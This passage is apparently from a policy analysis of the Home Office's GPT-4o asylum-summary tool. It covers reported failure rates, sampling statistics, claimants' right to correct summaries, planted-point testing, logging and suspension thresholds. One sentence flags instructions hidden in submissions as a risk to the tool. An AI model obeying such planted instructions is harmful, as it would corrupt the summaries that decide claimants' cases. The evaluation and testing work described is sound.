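The tool went live for all asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026, although the evaluation had recommended fixing its known limitations first and monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback. He pointed to existing quality checks on decisions, which cover whether all the submitted documents were considered but may never include a check of the summary.

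In a reply to a freedom of information request quoted by Illingworth, the Home Office said its specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The results for the other 19 are unexplained. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the same second-stage result, a first-stage failure rate of 22%, and that the checks took place between April and July.

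Open Rights Group compares that rate with the pilot's 9% and concludes that errors have become more common. The gap is too large to be chance, but the marking also changed. In the pilot, a summary could fail because information was missing, but in the later checks that alone was not enough to fail it. This change should have lowered the failure rate, so the rise is worrying. But markers may have become stricter about accuracy or chosen harder cases, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the summaries themselves got worse.

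The two-stage results allow several readings.

| Reading | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage failures | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| The same, without the 19 unexplained summaries | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| The 19 also count as failures | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| The second stage rechecked doubtful cases and confirmed 30 | 30 of 203 | 15% |
| The second stage found 30 failures that the first had missed | 75 of 203 | 37% |

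Even the lowest figure is well above 9%. The Home Office could settle which figure is right by publishing its marking instructions and the result for each summary.

Open Rights Group's claim that the summaries have no quality assurance is too strong, because specialists checked 203 of them. Its efficiency figures are also hard to interpret. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the group found monthly asylum decisions had fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain both changes, and saving 23 minutes would make little difference to a wait of weeks or months. The figures are therefore not evidence that the tool slows caseworkers down, or that it has improved efficiency.

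The Home Office's main defence is that caseworkers must read all the evidence, so a faulty summary should not decide anyone's case. If they do read it all, most errors in a summary are harmless. But 84% of the decision makers who answered Tuckett's survey in 2025 thought senior managers put quantity before quality, and people under that pressure have a reason to skip pages. According to Illingworth, the department also says it will not commission an independent audit because the tool is still in "early deployment and iteration". An audit would be most useful at that stage, before mistakes have affected more people.

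### What 203 checks can show

The uncertainty in a failure rate depends on how many summaries someone checks. For a random sample of $n$ summaries with a failure rate of $\hat p$, a 95% interval is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 45 failures in 203 checks, $\hat p$ is 0.222 and the margin is 0.057, so the true rate probably lies between 16% and 28%. Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, but that percentage matters less than it seems, because 203 random checks would be almost as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000. The 203 checks are enough to show a serious problem. If they were a random sample, between 11,500 and 19,500 of the 70,000 summaries would have failed the same check. If specialists picked cases they thought were difficult, the number would be lower.

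Finding no faults in 300 checked summaries does not rule out a fault rate of nearly 1%. If a share $p$ of all summaries is faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 checks is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 1%. Among 70,000 cases, a 1% fault rate would affect 700 people. Dividing three by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of the highest fault rate compatible with a perfect result, which is 1% for 300 checks and 5% for 60.

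Waiting for complaints can't replace testing. The Home Office gave caseworkers an email inbox for reporting bad summaries and received seven reports in four months. If about 22% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers reported roughly one in every 2,200 faulty summaries. Illingworth rightly says that the seven reports are evidence of how well the inbox worked, not of how good the summaries were.

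### The right to see and correct a summary

Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that asylum claimants could best spot a faulty summary but cannot see or correct it. Norris explained that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools and that AI has not changed this.

An AI summary differs from a caseworker's notes, which stay private and which nobody expects claimants to approve. A caseworker who takes notes has at least read the transcript, whereas an AI summary can be the first thing they see. A fault in the tool can also affect every case in the country, while one caseworker's bad habits affect only their own cases. The barristers Open Rights Group consulted also think that refusing to let people correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data may break data protection law.

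The Home Office could send the claimant or their lawyer the summary and the transcript, in a language they understand, and allow a week or so for corrections. Each correction would have to cite a passage in the transcript. This would keep the procedure from becoming a second interview and address the worry that people will use it to improve their story. The caseworker should see the original summary and the correction side by side, because simply replacing the summary would hide the error from anyone who monitors the tool. Claimants can add new information in a separate statement.

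This would take time and money, mainly for translation. A cheaper version would give claimants only a list of the main facts recorded, such as who threatened them, when and why. It would miss errors of tone but catch many of the errors that could make an honest account look inconsistent.

In a public consultation, the department can send each submitter the position list's entries for their submission and ask whether anything is missing. A hospital would notice at once if its letter had been filed under "noise". The organiser of a campaign letter could check its entry once on behalf of all 240 signers. The department has to send the message while the decision is still open, and submitters should be able to report an omission without writing a new letter.

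A department that receives corrections from submitters still has to draw its own sample of summaries to check, because the number of corrections does not measure accuracy. People with lawyers, good English or a strong interest in the outcome will find more errors than others, so a group that sends few corrections may just have had less help.

### Tests before a tool goes live

A department can test for omissions before launch by planting points it already knows are important. For consultations, staff could add a point like the hospitals' to one letter from an old consultation, then to three, six and twenty. They should word it differently each time, spread the letters through the file, and include other letters on a similar subject, such as health and sleep, to test whether the tool wrongly merges them. For asylum interviews, they could add a single sentence about torture near the end, a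 date given as "around June", or a passage in which the claimant corrects the interpreter.

The planted passages have to read like the rest of the text, or the test will be too easy. Staff who did not build the tool should write them and keep some of them secret from the developers. By the shortcut above, 60 tests without a failure support a claim that the tool loses fewer than 5% of such points, and 300 without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1%.

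Caseworkers should write notes on some of the same transcripts, and markers should judge these notes and the AI summaries without knowing which is which, as ASIC's markers did. The check failed 22% of the AI summaries, but nobody knows how many caseworkers' notes would fail it. If 30% did, the tool might be an improvement.

Departments need to repeat the tests whenever they change the model or prompt. Both Home Office asylum tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could also make different ones, which a department would not know about until it had tested the model.

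### Sampling by type of submission

Once the tool is in use, a random sample gives the overall failure rate but can miss a failure that affects one group. Suppose 5% of interviews are in languages that the tool handles badly, and 40% of those summaries are faulty, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall rate would be only 6.75%, and a random sample of 200 would include about ten interviews in those languages. A stratified sample avoids this by drawing a set number of cases of each type. For asylum cases, the types could include language, nationality, length of interview and kind of claim. For consultations, they could include individuals, businesses, public bodies, very short submissions and submissions with attachments. To calculate an overall rate from such a sample, the department has to weight each type by its share of all cases.

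Suppose the Home Office checked 200 random summaries over four months, plus 60 from each of ten less common types. At 90 minutes each, the 800 checks would take 1,200 hours. If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases, it saves almost 27,000 hours, and the checks would use less than 5% of that time. The department could hardly claim this saving while arguing that the checks take too long.

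The markers must be able to fail a summary for a missing fact. Two people should mark some of the summaries independently, because a failure rate that depends on who did the marking is of little use.

### Prompts, logs and results

The public should be able to read the tool's prompt, the definition of a failure, and how many summaries were checked and how many failed for each type. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has not published its prompts or an entry for its asylum tools in the government's register of algorithms. Consult does have an entry there.

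Publishing a prompt creates little risk that people will manipulate the tool if the prompt only describes how to summarise, since knowing that the tool lists dates and threats does not help anyone invent a credible account. Instructions hidden in a submission are a greater danger, and keeping the prompt secret does little to prevent them.

For each summary, the log should record the source text, the model and prompt versions, the output and any later edits. It should also record whether the official opened the originals and for how long, which would help settle the dispute over whether caseworkers still read the transcripts. Norris has said that questions put to a tool are logged and auditable, apparently referring to the Home Office's policy search. Logs of asylum summaries contain intimate details and cannot be public, but claimants should be able to see their own, and an independent auditor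 should be able to see them all.

### When to suspend the tool

A department should decide before launch what result would make it stop using the summaries, because it will be easy to find reasons to continue afterwards. The rule below assumes that the department checks 200 summaries at random and accepts a fault rate of at most 5%. That limit is only an example, and asylum cases may need a lower one.

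| Failures in 200 checks | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Continue |
| 5 to 15 | Check every summary before use, as in the pilot, and look for the cause |
| 16 or more | Suspend the tool |

If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of four or fewer failures would be under 3%, and the chance of 16 or more about 4%. The department would therefore rarely continue with a bad tool or suspend an acceptable one. The middle row covers inconclusive results. The Home Office's 45 failures in 203 checks would have led to suspension.

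Some errors are so serious that a department should act on the first one, without waiting to measure how often they occur. If a summary leaves out a claim of torture or confuses the persecutor with the victim, the department should stop using the tool for that type of case until it knows the cause.

Suspending an approved tool also carries a risk, because caseworkers may turn to one that nobody monitors. Tuckett found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, and 15% of surveyed decision makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. During a suspension, the department could give caseworkers the kind of transcript index that Open Rights Group's barristers suggested.

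It also has to review the decisions already made using the faulty version. Staff can find every such case in the logs, start with the refusals, compare each summary with its transcript, and reopen any case in which a missing or wrong fact could have changed the result.
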